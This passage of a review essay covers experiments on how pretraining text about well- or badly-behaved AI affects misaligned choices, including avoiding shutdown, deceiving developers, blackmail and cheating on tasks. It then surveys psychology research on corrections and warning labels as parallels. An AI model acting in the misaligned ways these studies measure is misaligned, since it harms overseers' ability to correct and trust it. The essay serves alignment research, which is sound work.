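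The researchers also made versions in which the documents appeared only in the final billion tokens of training. All the models then went through the same post-training. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action in the scenarios that had matching documents. The last column gives the rate when the system prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

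| Training data | Base model | After post-training | With "harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misbehaving AI added at the end | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 15% | 9% |

The researchers asked each two-option question with the options in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The base model trained on ordinary web text chose it 45% of the time, which is close to guessing and so only weak evidence that the internet teaches models to misbehave. The model with added misbehaviour chose it 51% of the time and could have been guessing. The clear effects are the drop to 9% with good examples throughout, and the changes to 1%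 and 74% when the documents came last.

Removing discussion of AI helped less than adding good examples. A keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which the researchers replaced with repeats of others. It flagged stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000, but also much harmless discussion of AI. The drop from 45% to 31% is therefore the effect of training on very little text about AI of any kind, and it is hard to say which part of the removed text mattered.

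In many of the documents about well-behaved AI, the AI considers deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown, the document explains why this might be tempting, and the AI then does the right thing. Both these documents and Enkhbayar's warnings present harmful behaviour as wrong, but they had opposite effects, probably because of what follows in the text. Enkhbayar's model was trained to predict insecure code after "DO NOT USE", while these documents trained the model to predict good conduct after a description of the temptation. If this is right, whether a text condemns the behaviour matters less than whether it goes on to show the bad action or a good one. Neither study tested this directly. An experimenter could do so by adding a condemnation to each account of misbehaving AI and leaving the rest unchanged.

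### What survives post-training

The benefit of good examples largely survived post-training. With the "harmless" prompt, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Without a system prompt, the first model's rate rose slightly, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, rather than AI that deceives or seeks power.

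Accounts of misbehaving AI had opposite effects depending on when they appeared in training. The model trained on them throughout misbehaved less often than the one trained on ordinary web text (27% against 35%), while the model trained on them at the end misbehaved more often (46%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure might make the behaviour easier for post-training to target, much as adding 4chan posts made toxicity easier to remove. They trained each model only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

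A model can also get a low misalignment score without added good examples. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of similar size, chose the misaligned action 15% of the time without a system prompt, about the same as the models with added good examples. Adding the good examples slightly lowered general ability, by two to four points on average across seven tests. The examples also didn't prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned the models on narrow bad behaviour.

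### How far the effect reaches

The test questions were close to the training documents. Tice and colleagues wrote the documents around the scenarios in 2,671 of their questions, so a model could do well by learning what the AI in each kind of story does. They wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, which were drawn from a textbook on AI safety. Good examples lowered the rate of misaligned choices on these questions from 40% to 6%, which shows that the model had not simply memorised answers. But these questions had the same two-option format as the others and dealt with similar dangers.

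For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained it on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. One version got the accounts of well-behaved AI, one got the accounts of misbehaving AI, and one skipped this step. All three then had reasoning training on mathematics, programming and question answering, but no safety training, which might have hidden the differences between them.

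On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions came out in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller and all three chose the aligned action more often than the original models had. The pattern disappeared in conversation. OpenAI used seven tests, including compliance with its published rules for model behaviour and deception in situations drawn from real ChatGPT conversations. The models trained on good and bad documents had similar results on five of them. Of the other two, the model trained on good documents did better on a blackmail test, and the one trained on bad documents did better on difficult questions about human well-being.

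On every conversation test, the models trained with either kind of document did at least as well as the model trained without them. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI alignment may have helped whether the AI in the text behaved well or badly, perhaps because it made failures more noticeable to the model and so easier to correct with reinforcement learning. This resembles Tice and colleagues' finding that accounts of misbehaviour early in training led to better behaviour after post-training. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as programming tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

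The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results diverge. Tice and colleagues trained on the documents throughout pretraining in some runs, while OpenAI added them only after pretraining. OpenAI's model was also more capable, had long reasoning training and reasoned before each answer. OpenAI still found a weaker form of the original effect when it repeated the original test, so the effect seems real but narrow.

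Training on other kinds of documents may generalize better. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training on documents about Claude's constitution (its written principles), together with stories about AI behaving admirably, improved alignment in situations very different from those in the text. By contrast, training Claude directly on ethical dilemmas similar to the blackmail test reduced blackmail in that test but did not reduce misalignment in a broader automated audit. Anthropic's documents explain why an AI should behave in a certain way, while the documents in the other two studies mostly show what an AI did in one situation. That difference might explain the better result, but the studies also used different models and tests.

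*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used an invented world to test how much description alone can teach. Models assigned trading runs to crews, following either a charter of fair rules or the lowest price. One model with 110 billion weights trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model that trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, then on the same examples, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

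The effect was fragile. When 164 of the examples (2%) showed the dispatcher choosing the cheapest crew against the charter, the first model's adherence to the charter fell from 90% to 13%, though it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation. Some of the training documents showed dispatchers applying the rules to particular cases. When the researchers replaced these demonstrations with general descriptions for two of the rules, the models followed those rules less often. Enkhbayar found a similar gap between prose about insecure code and the code itself. In both experiments, the models learned more from examples of a behaviour than from descriptions of it. Text that only discusses misconduct therefore probably teaches less of it than examples would, and the same limit applies to text that only recommends good conduct.

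### Tagging accounts of misaligned AI

Turner proposed conditional training as an alternative to deleting text about misaligned AI. Developers would put one tag on text that portrays AI as dangerous and another on the rest, then run the finished model with the second tag. The model would still learn what researchers fear and why.

Some readers objected to removing such text. One of them hoped to use slightly superhuman AI to align much more powerful systems, and saw no way for it to do so without knowing how alignment fails. Readers also doubted that ignorance would last, since a capable model could work out for itself that deception is useful. Turner replied that models could still know that deception exists. The concern is that training on statements like "AI deceives" makes a model more likely to deceive, and learning about deception later, from a prompt, would probably have a weaker effect.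 This reply answers the second objection better than the first, which is a reason to prefer tagging such text to deleting it.

Tice and colleagues' filtered model suggests a drawback of deletion. It scored better on the alignment questions than the model trained on ordinary web text, but it also scored higher on traits such as manipulativeness in a personality test that asked how an AI would respond to various situations. The researchers think the filtered model had learned too little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random.

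Another reader suggested having an AI insert sentences into the dangerous documents to make them safer, in effect adding written warnings on a very large scale. Enkhbayar's experiment is a reason for caution, especially with documents that show an AI's misconduct step by step, because the model would still be trained on the same account even with a sentence of disapproval added.

A tag can also identify a good character instead of bad text. Tice and colleagues trained a model on 28,872 stories about an admirable being whose name was a new special token. When they told the model that it was this being, it chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary web text, but more often than models trained on the direct accounts of well-behaved AI. The researchers added the stories to data they had already cleared of discussion about AI, so at least part of the improvement over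 ordinary web text may have come from the filtering. They suspect that the stories contained too much plot and scenery. One of Turner's readers worried that if an AI had its own token, a hostile prompt might turn the model into the character's opposite, and it might then show all the bad behaviour at once.

O'Brien and colleagues came closer to tagging the bad behaviour, with their "quarantine" token and critical notes on dangerous advice. When they put the token in the system prompt, misaligned answers rose sharply, to about the level of a comparison model without the protective training. The notes explaining what was wrong with the advice had not taught the model to avoid it when the tag was present. However, their documents were about an assistant giving risky advice, while Turner was worried about stories and research papers.

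## Why do people keep relying on information they know was corrected?

People keep using a claim after being clearly told it is false. They may remember the correction and still reason from the claim a few minutes later, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A leading explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in people's understanding of what happened, and they fill it with the only cause they have heard. Corrections still help a good deal, and they work best when they offer an alternative explanation.

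### The warehouse fire

In 1988 the psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow wrote a series of short reports about a warehouse fire, in which a later report corrected an earlier one. Many later experiments use their story or a similar one. For *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave a version to 64 students at the University of Michigan, in a booklet of 13 messages, one per page. The students read at their own pace and could not turn back.

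Two of the three groups read in the fifth message that a storage closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. A police investigator then corrected this, saying the closet had been empty before the fire. One group read the correction immediately, in message 6, and the other in message 12. The control group learned from the start that the closet was empty and never read about paint or gas.

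The students wrote down what they remembered, did an unrelated task for ten minutes, and then answered a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts from the reports, and ten called for inferences, such as why the fire was so intense or why an insurer might refuse to pay. A student who blamed exploding cylinders or a careless owner was reasoning from the withdrawn message.

| Average per student | Corrected at once | Corrected later | Never told of paint or gas |
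|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit careless storage | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Direct mentions of the paint or gas | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Students who recalled the correction | 91% | 100% | Not applicable |

Forgetting can't explain this, because nearly everyone recalled the correction, and the pattern was the same when Johnson and Seifert left out the few who didn't. A failure to revise conclusions drawn before the correction can't explain much of it either. The group corrected at once had almost no time to draw any, and the questions were about details of the fire, such as toxic fumes, that came up only after the correction. These students must have gone back to a message they knew was wrong and used it.

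The effect was very large in the version that Johnson and Seifert published in a journal in 1994. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, give it as d = 1.52, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 1.52 standard deviations. They repeated the experiment online in French, with 21 people who read the false message and its correction and 23 who read neither, and confirmed the original result. An experiment with groups this small can reliably detect only a large effect, so the replication is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

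### Why a replacement works better than a denial

People kept using the false claim about paint and gas because it explained the fire, not merely because the materials had been mentioned. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, tested this by telling one group that a shop across the street from the warehouse sold oil paint and gas cylinders, so the materials had no part in the fire. Four in five of these students could later recall what the shop sold, but they averaged only 1.13 answers involving such materials. The average was 3.88 for students who read that the materials were in the closet, and 3.40 for those who also read that they weren't. When asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas.

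In a second experiment, with 81 students, some read only that the closet had been empty, while others then also read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances.

| What the reports contained | Answers that fit paint and gas | Answers that fit arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
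| Paint and gas, then a denial and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The denial alone made almost no difference. When students also read that arson could explain the fire, they gave nearly as few answers based on paint and gas as students who had never read about them. Johnson and Seifert suggest that people want a connected chain of causes and will keep a discredited link if removing it would break the chain. But no group read about the arson without the denial, so the experiment can't show how much the denial contributed once students had another explanation.

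The last column, however, shows that students with the arson explanation for the fire still mentioned the paint or gas more than three times each, without adding that the report was wrong.

A denial can also introduce a claim to people who have never heard it. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers gave their control group only the correction, which named the paint and the cylinders. This group referred to the materials as often as the people who had read the false report first. The researchers took this as a sign that the wording of the correction had given people the idea. Laurent and colleagues point out that it could equally mean the correction had worked, and that both groups mentioned the materials only as often as people who had never read about them would. A third group that read nothing about the materials would have settled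 the question.

### Warning people in advance

Ullrich Ecker and colleagues ran an experiment in which they told people about the continued influence effect before giving them anything to read. The 125 students read about a minibus accident. An early message said the passengers were elderly people returning to a nursing home, and a later one said they were not. The researchers then counted answers that assumed the passengers were old, such as that they had trouble getting out because they were frail. One of the researchers describes the experiment on the website Shaping Tomorrow's World.

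With no correction, students made 5.06 such references on average, and a plain correction reduced this only to 4.04, a drop that could have been chance. Students who first read that the media don't always check their facts averaged 3.36, and those who first read a detailed account of the continued influence effect, with two examples, averaged 2.12. A correction that replaced the elderly passengers with college hockey players returning from a victory party worked about as well (2.22). The warned students wrote as much as the others and remembered the rest of the story just as well, so the warning had not simply made them cautious about answering.

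In a second experiment, the researchers combined the detailed warning with the hockey players. The average fell to 1.04, but 17 of 42 students still referred to elderly passengers at least once. People who read about hockey players from the beginning never did. The researchers asked 17 of the students whether they had believed the correction, and those who had doubts relied on the false detail no more than those who believed it. This suggests that disbelief was not the main cause, although the group was very small.

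The successful warning described a mistake in reasoning that the readers were about to make, and they could watch for it while they answered. It did not identify the false statement. A tag on a training passage is more like the plain correction, which was much less effective.

### How large is the effect?

The averages depend heavily on which experiments are pooled. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 results from 6,878 people. Misinformation had a very large effect on belief (d = 2.41 to 3.08), and corrections removed a large part of it (d = 1.14 to 1.33), but a substantial influence remained (d = 0.75 to 1.06). At d = 0.75, the average person who had read a false claim and its correction would rely on the claim more heavily than 77% of people who had never seen it.

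Walter and Tukachinsky (2019) found a much smaller effect in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, which covered 32 studies and 6,527 people. The influence that remained after correction was a correlation of 0.05 (a d of about 0.1), only just distinguishable from zero. With an effect that size, the earlier 77% would become 54%. Both teams agree that some influence survives, but their estimates are too far apart to be summarized by a single number.

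Comparing studies, Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they formed a coherent account, matched the audience's worldview or came from the source of the original error. Corrections worked less well after people had heard the claim several times or believed it for a while. The benefit of coherence is consistent with the warehouse experiments.

### Do people believe a sentence in order to understand it?

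In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) proposed that the problem starts earlier, at the moment of reading. They compared the mind to a library that needs to separate fiction from fact. The librarian could put a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on everything else, so that a book with no tag would be one nobody had checked yet. Or the librarian could save effort by tagging only the novels, but then a new, untagged novel would look exactly like a work of fact.

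Gilbert and colleagues attribute the first system to Descartes, who thought people could understand an idea before deciding whether to accept it. The second follows Spinoza, who thought that understanding an idea meant accepting it, and that rejecting it took a further step. The two systems give the same answers if the librarian has time to finish, so the researchers interrupted the work.

Thirty-five students learned what they took to be Hopi words from sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor". Most of the sentences were followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button. This interruption had no real effect on memory for true sentences, which students identified correctly 58% of the time with it and 55% without it. But it reduced correct identification of false sentences from 55% to 35%, and increased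 how often students mistook them for true ones from 21% to 33%.

This is what we would expect from the second library, but the evidence from this one experiment is thin. Each student saw only two interrupted false sentences, and the rise from 21% to 33% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a second experiment, the effect remained when the label came before the statement. In a third, merely understanding a false statement made people more likely to consider it true later.

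*You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, tests the same idea on a more serious decision. People read crime reports in which the colour of the print showed which statements were false, and then recommended prison sentences. Readers who could concentrate gave 7.03 years on average when the false statements made the crime sound worse, and 6.03 when they made it sound milder. Readers who also had to watch for a particular digit in a stream of numbers gave 11.15 and 5.83 years. Both groups could see the labels throughout, but using them took attention that the second group didn't have.

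Critics object that the Hopi sentences were unusually hard to reject. Readers knew nothing about twyrins that they could check a sentence against, and learning that a twyrin is not a doctor told them almost nothing. In 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues included some statements that are informative even when false. For example, if it is false that someone eats meat, you still learn about that person's diet. Interrupting people no longer made them remember those statements as true. Later experiments gave a similar result with claims that readers could check against things they knew well. Automatic belief therefore seems to be more a risk when people are busy and the subject is new to them than a general rule of comprehension.

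### Losing the "not"

A reader may reject a claim at the time but later forget that it was false. One explanation is that memory stores the claim and its negation separately, and the claim is easier to retrieve. Shaping Tomorrow's World calls the stored negation a negation tag, and explains that quick, automatic recall can bring back the claim without it. First Draft's *The psychology of misinformation* gives the example of a doctored video that makes a politician look drunk. Someone who reads that the video is fake may later remember the drunk politician but not the correction.

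Ruth Mayo, Yaacov Schul and Eugene Burnstein showed in 2004 that people are more likely to forget a negation when the negated word has no ready opposite. People can store "not tidy" as "messy", so they don't have to remember the "not". With a word like "charismatic", which has no ready opposite, they have to remember both the word and the negation. In the experiments, descriptions like "not charismatic" also brought to mind the qualities they denied.

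This resembles the finding about arson. Readers can remember "innocent" as an idea in itself, as they can the petrol-soaked rags, while "not guilty" and "the closet was empty" only negate an idea. But the two accounts differ on what goes wrong. Nearly all of Johnson and Seifert's students could report the correction when asked, so they hadn't lost the "not" altogether. At most, they failed to retrieve it while answering other questions.

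### Familiar claims and forgotten sources

People tend to find a claim more believable when it feels familiar, and a warning has to repeat the claim to deny it. In 2005 Ian Skurnik and colleagues showed younger and older adults a series of health claims labelled true or false, some once and others three times. Shortly afterwards, the older adults were better at identifying a false claim if they had seen it labelled false three times. Three days later, the repetition made them more likely to remember the claim as true, because they had forgotten the context but still recognised the claim.

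The sleeper effect is an older example of a message continuing to influence people who had reason to doubt it. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles on topics such as atomic submarines. They attributed each article to either a trusted source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, or a distrusted one, such as *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. At first, many more students adopted an article's view when they trusted the source. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because the trusted articles had lost influence and the distrusted ones had gained some. The students had not completely forgotten where the articles came from. In a 1953 experiment, Hovland and Herbert Kelman reminded people of the speaker after several weeks, and the difference between trusted and distrusted speakers returned.

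The effect proved hard to reproduce, and in 2004 Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín reviewed the experiments to find out when it occurs. It was strongest when the message and the reason for doubting it both made a strong initial impression, and when the reason came after the message. A message can recover a lot of influence only if it was persuasive to begin with and the reason for doubt suppressed much of that influence.

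Familiarity and the sleeper effect both take time to develop, so neither explains the warehouse results well, since students relied on the retracted information within the hour, while the correction was still fresh. They may explain why a correction that works at first has worn off a week later.

### Do corrections backfire?

A correction that repeats a false claim might do more harm than good by making the claim more familiar. Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012), in *Misinformation and Its Correction*, warned of this "familiarity backfire effect" and advised writers to concentrate on the facts and avoid repeating the myth. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a political backfire effect, in which American conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had none.

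Neither version of the backfire effect has held up as a general rule. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found no reliable backfire. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tests the familiarity version where it should be strongest, on people who learn of a false claim only from its correction. They relied on the claim no more than people who had read neither the claim nor the correction, whether they were questioned immediately or a week later.

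Corrections still sometimes fail or backfire. In *When scientific sources fail to convince*, Lande-Brenner, Ecker and Mayo (2026) simulated a WhatsApp conversation containing disinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. A correction that cited scientific sources backfired in early 2021, when much about the vaccines was still uncertain, and had no effect on vaccine sceptics in 2024. Encouraging people to think about evidence made such corrections more effective. The corrections probably failed because people distrusted the source rather than because they were familiar with the claim.

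A recent dispute shows how an average can make a partial success look like a failure. Chan and Albarracín (2023) pooled studies of false scientific claims and concluded that attempts to debunk them were on average unsuccessful, with an effect of d = 0.19, which became 0.11 after they fixed coding errors. Neither figure was significantly different from zero. But the average combined how far a correction lowered belief, counted as a positive, with how much false belief remained, counted as a negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to wrongly concluding that a diet did nothing for someone who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five, because the five pounds lost and the five still to lose average to zero.

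Simmons reanalysed correction and persistence separately and got 0.48 and −0.39, but advised readers not to cite either number because the studies differed so much. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, also blame the null result on pooling two kinds of effect. In their reply, Chan and Albarracín give 0.39 for correction alone (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50) and write that they never suggested corrections had no effect. They pooled the measurements partly because only 28% of the experiments reported both. Pooling is a reasonable way to compare types of correction, but a poor basis for deciding whether corrections work, because a score of zero means that the effect of the correction and the surviving false belief were equally large.

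Corrections seem to work less well outside the laboratory. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) pooled 65 studies and found that the effect of corrections, expressed as a correlation, was 0.48 for claims that researchers had made up and 0.14 for misinformation already in circulation. People have often heard the circulating misinformation many times and may have their own reasons for believing it.

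Warning labels on social media posts resemble tags on pretraining text more than a police investigator's second message does. Cameron Martel and David Rand reviewed the research on these labels in 2023 and concluded that they generally reduce both belief in false posts and willingness to share them. Because belief and sharing are different outcomes, a label meant to change conduct needs to be tested for its effect on conduct.

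### Before, during or after reading

Nadia Brashier and colleagues found in 2021 that labelling news headlines as true or false worked best when the label came after the headline, even though a warning beforehand gives people a chance to read sceptically. In their study, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. The word "true" or "false" appeared just before, alongside or just after each headline, and a control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without labels. Labels after the headline had reduced misjudgements by 25.3% compared with the control group, labels alongside it by 8.6% and labels before it by 5.7%.

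A label shown afterwards may work like feedback. Readers have already made a guess and learn whether it was right, which is easier to remember than a label they saw first. The result is specific to short headlines and one-word labels, but other work has found a similar pattern. In Walter and Murphy's review, rebuttals had an effect of 0.38 and forewarnings 0.16. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* also reports that corrections after the false claim generally worked better than warnings before it, though both helped.

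The students in Ecker's study did benefit from a warning at the start, but unlike a one-word label, it explained how the mistake happens. They could apply that explanation when they answered the questions about fifteen minutes after reading. How much the timing of a warning matters therefore depends partly on what the warning contains and whether people can still use it when they need it.

The effect of a correction fades, even when the correction works at first. In the experiment on standalone corrections, which also included people who had read the misinformation, correction accounted for 49% of the otherwise unexplained variation in answers when people were questioned immediately, and 7% a week later. The effect of the misinformation also fell, from 43% to 15%, so people were forgetting the false claim too, but the correction's effect fell more.

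Some of these explanations could apply to a model trained by next-token prediction. The gap in the story is the most likely to carry over. If someone asks why a fire was so fierce, and the training text links only gas cylinders to that fire, the cylinders may remain the most probable answer despite a denial. A model could also learn the link between a subject and a claim more firmly than it learns the "not". Gilbert's account applies in a limited sense, because next-token training has no separate step for rejecting a claim unless the developer adds one. Repetition makes a claim more probable, even without a feeling of familiarity. Distraction by a tone and the gradual forgetting of a source depend on human attention and memory. A model's weights don't change between uses, so a label could stop having an effect only through further training or a prompt that doesn't trigger what the model learned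 from it. The advice to put the label last doesn't transfer either, because a label there comes too late to affect how the model learns the passage.

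## When do warning labels change what people do?

A warning label can change what people do without changing what they believe. In one large trial, smokers with pictures of disease on their cigarette packets tried to quit more often than other smokers, although they didn't rate smoking as more harmful. Other labels have had no effect, and a few seem to have encouraged the behaviour they were meant to prevent. Labels have worked best when people accepted the reason for the warning and saw it while choosing. Labels with wording that presented the behaviour as common have done badly.

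### Learning an act and performing it

In 1965 the psychologist Albert Bandura showed that children can learn an act without performing it. He had 66 nursery-school children watch a film in which an adult attacked a Bobo doll, an inflatable toy that bounces back up when hit. The film had three endings. In one, a second adult rewarded the attacker with sweets, soft drinks and praise for being a "strong champion". In another, the second adult scolded the attacker for being a "big bully", according to Texas Wesleyan University. In the third, nothing happened to the attacker.

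Each child then played alone in a room with a Bobo doll and other toys. According to UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, children who had seen the attacker punished copied fewer of the attacks than children in the other two groups. Bandura then offered every child stickers and juice for each of the adult's acts they could reproduce, and the difference between the groups disappeared. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Imitating the Actions of Others* reports that nearly all the children could now imitate what they had seen, including the aggression.

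Bandura concluded that seeing the punishment had affected what the children did but not what they learned. A language model's disposition and ability differ in the same way, and the experiment is the closest human parallel to a tag that suppresses a behaviour without erasing it. Lee and colleagues' model, described earlier, mostly failed hazardous biology questions until a special token came before the answer. The stickers and juice similarly brought out what the children who had seen the punishment had learned. If Bandura had stopped after the free play, he might have concluded that these children had learned less.

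The parallel with Bandura's experiment is imperfect, because the children only watched the attack, while a language model in training practises predicting every word of a harmful passage, even when the passage is tagged as harmful. The children could also expect to be scolded themselves, which has no counterpart in next-token training.

Critics of the Bobo doll experiments object that the toy is made for hitting, so children who hit it may just be playing with it as the adult did. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about violence towards people, but it doesn't weaken the distinction between learning and performance. A smaller problem is that the reward test always came second, after the children had played in the room without anyone scolding them, so some of their caution might have worn off even without the rewards.

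### Labels that attract

A warning can also make people want the thing it warns about. Bushman, a psychologist who has tested many warning labels, contrasts two theories. The "forbidden fruit" theory predicts that a warning makes a product more attractive, and the "tainted fruit" theory predicts that it makes the product less attractive. One argument for the forbidden fruit theory is that people dislike losing a freedom and try to recover it, which psychologists call reactance.

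In 1996 Brad Bushman and Angela Stack gave 360 American college students descriptions of twelve invented television films. Warnings about violence made the films more attractive. Nije Bijvank, Konijn and colleagues found a similar effect in 2009 among 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 who read descriptions of video games. The stricter the age label, the more attractive the children found the game, Fox News reported, and labels for violent content appealed most to children who tended to do the opposite of what they were told.

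These effects are modest. A 2003 review by Bushman and Joanne Cantor found an average effect size of 0.21 for children and adolescents. Across all participants, it was 0.25 for males and almost zero (0.003) for females. Labels deterred children under eight.

Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, argued that the experiments had exaggerated the labels' influence. Participants usually read a short description without pictures, while the warning was conspicuous. Bushman and Stack had printed their warning in capital letters surrounded by asterisks. In an earlier experiment that used real album covers, a "Parental Advisory" label of normal size made the music less attractive.

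Gosselt and colleagues showed 657 Dutch pupils the full covers of real but little-known DVDs and games, with the usual small symbols in their usual places. The pupils rated how attractive each one was, from 1 to 10. The average was 6.00 with no age symbol, 6.02 when the symbol meant that the pupil was old enough and 6.01 when it meant that the pupil was too young. Symbols for violence, sex and bad language lowered the average among 9- to 11-year-olds from 6.45 to 6.12 but made no significant difference among 13- to 15-year-olds. Even the 270 pupils who scored high on both rebelliousness and thrill-seeking showed no attraction to the labels.

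With so many pupils, the study would almost certainly have detected an effect of the size in the 2003 review. Some pupils may not have noticed the symbols, although the younger ones must have noticed the content warnings, since the warnings put them off. A small symbol adds little to what a child can already see on a cover full of pictures, but when a film is described only in a paragraph of text, the warning may be the best evidence that it is exciting, and somebody looking for violence can use it as a recommendation. These studies all measured how attractive people found a product, so they are only indirect evidence about what people go on to watch or play.

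### Signs about what other visitors do

In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) measured actual theft at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona. Visitors were taking more than a ton of fossilised wood a month, and the park's own signs said so. The researchers placed marked pieces of wood along three paths and put one of four signs at the start of each path for two hours at a time. Over five weekends, 2,655 people walked past.

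| Message on the sign | Marked pieces stolen | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |

Cialdini and colleagues distinguish injunctive social norms, which are what people approve or disapprove of, from descriptive ones, which are what people commonly do. The sign about past thefts was meant as a complaint, but it also showed visitors that taking wood was common. Theft was nearly five times as high with that sign as with the plain request not to take any wood.

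The experiment doesn't show that the complaint increased theft, because the researchers had no path without a sign. The complaint led to significantly more theft than the other three signs combined, but not significantly more than the sign saying that most visitors leave the wood (p = 0.166). The statistical tests also treat each piece of wood as a separate decision, although one visitor could have taken several. Each sign stood for at most fifteen two-hour periods, so a few visitors who took many pieces could have changed the results.

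The park kept its signs because administrators trusted interviews with visitors more than the experiment. In those interviews, visitors had told rangers that learning about the scale of the theft would make them less likely to steal. Cialdini and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of the park's visitors, who numbered about a million a year, took wood, so a truthful sign could instead have described thieves as a small minority.

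Health campaigns have also backfired. Cialdini and colleagues cite a New Jersey suicide prevention programme that told teenagers how many young people kill themselves. Afterwards, the teenagers were more likely to see suicide as a possible solution to their own problems. Participants in a university programme in which young women described their eating disorders had more symptoms afterwards than before.

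This may be the human finding most relevant to tagged training text. An article condemning AI systems for deceiving their users expresses an injunctive norm, but it also adds another example of an AI system deceiving users, which is the worry described earlier.

### Evidence that jurors must ignore

Judges sometimes tell jurors to disregard evidence they have already heard, for example because the police obtained it illegally. Unlike people in most experiments on the continued influence effect, the jurors don't necessarily learn that the evidence is false, and they have to keep it out of their verdict even if they believe it.

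*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructing jurors to ignore it did not reliably cancel the effect. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* points out that appeals courts nevertheless treat such instructions as enough to protect a defendant's rights.

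The average hides a difference between reasons for excluding evidence. In a 1997 study by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors followed the instruction to disregard evidence when the judge said it was unreliable, but not when the judge excluded the same sort of evidence on a legal technicality. *Effective?* (2019), a blog post about jury research, concludes that a ruling's effect depends on the reason people see behind it. Jurors who want to convict the guilty have no use for unreliable evidence, but they can still learn who did it from a reliable confession that the police recorded illegally. To ignore that confession, they would have to act against their own idea of a fair verdict.

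How memorable the evidence is also matters. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found in two experiments that jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was ordinary, but leaned towards conviction more than the control group when it was unusual. An objection can itself draw attention to the evidence. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* describes how an objection can show jurors that a lawyer is worried about the testimony, which makes the testimony seem more important.

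A written warning in training data is more like excluding evidence on a technicality than finding it unreliable. Insecure code under the comment "DO NOT USE" usually runs, so it is still a good example of how to complete a programming task. The comment forbids using the code but doesn't make it less useful for predicting other code.

### Warnings about distressing material

Trigger warnings tell people that a text or film deals with something that may upset them, such as sexual assault. Supporters expect people to prepare themselves or stay away. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the experiments on these warnings and found little sign of either. The warnings did not change how upset people felt by the material or how much they learned from it, but they reliably made people feel worse while waiting for it.

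The results on avoidance were mixed. In some experiments the warning made no difference to whether people looked at the material, and in particular circumstances it made them more likely to look. The researchers suggested that this may also be a forbidden-fruit effect (Medical Xpress, 2023). But in *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students said that a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71% thought it would lead other people to. As with the visitors to the Petrified Forest, people's predictions were a poor guide to a label's effect.

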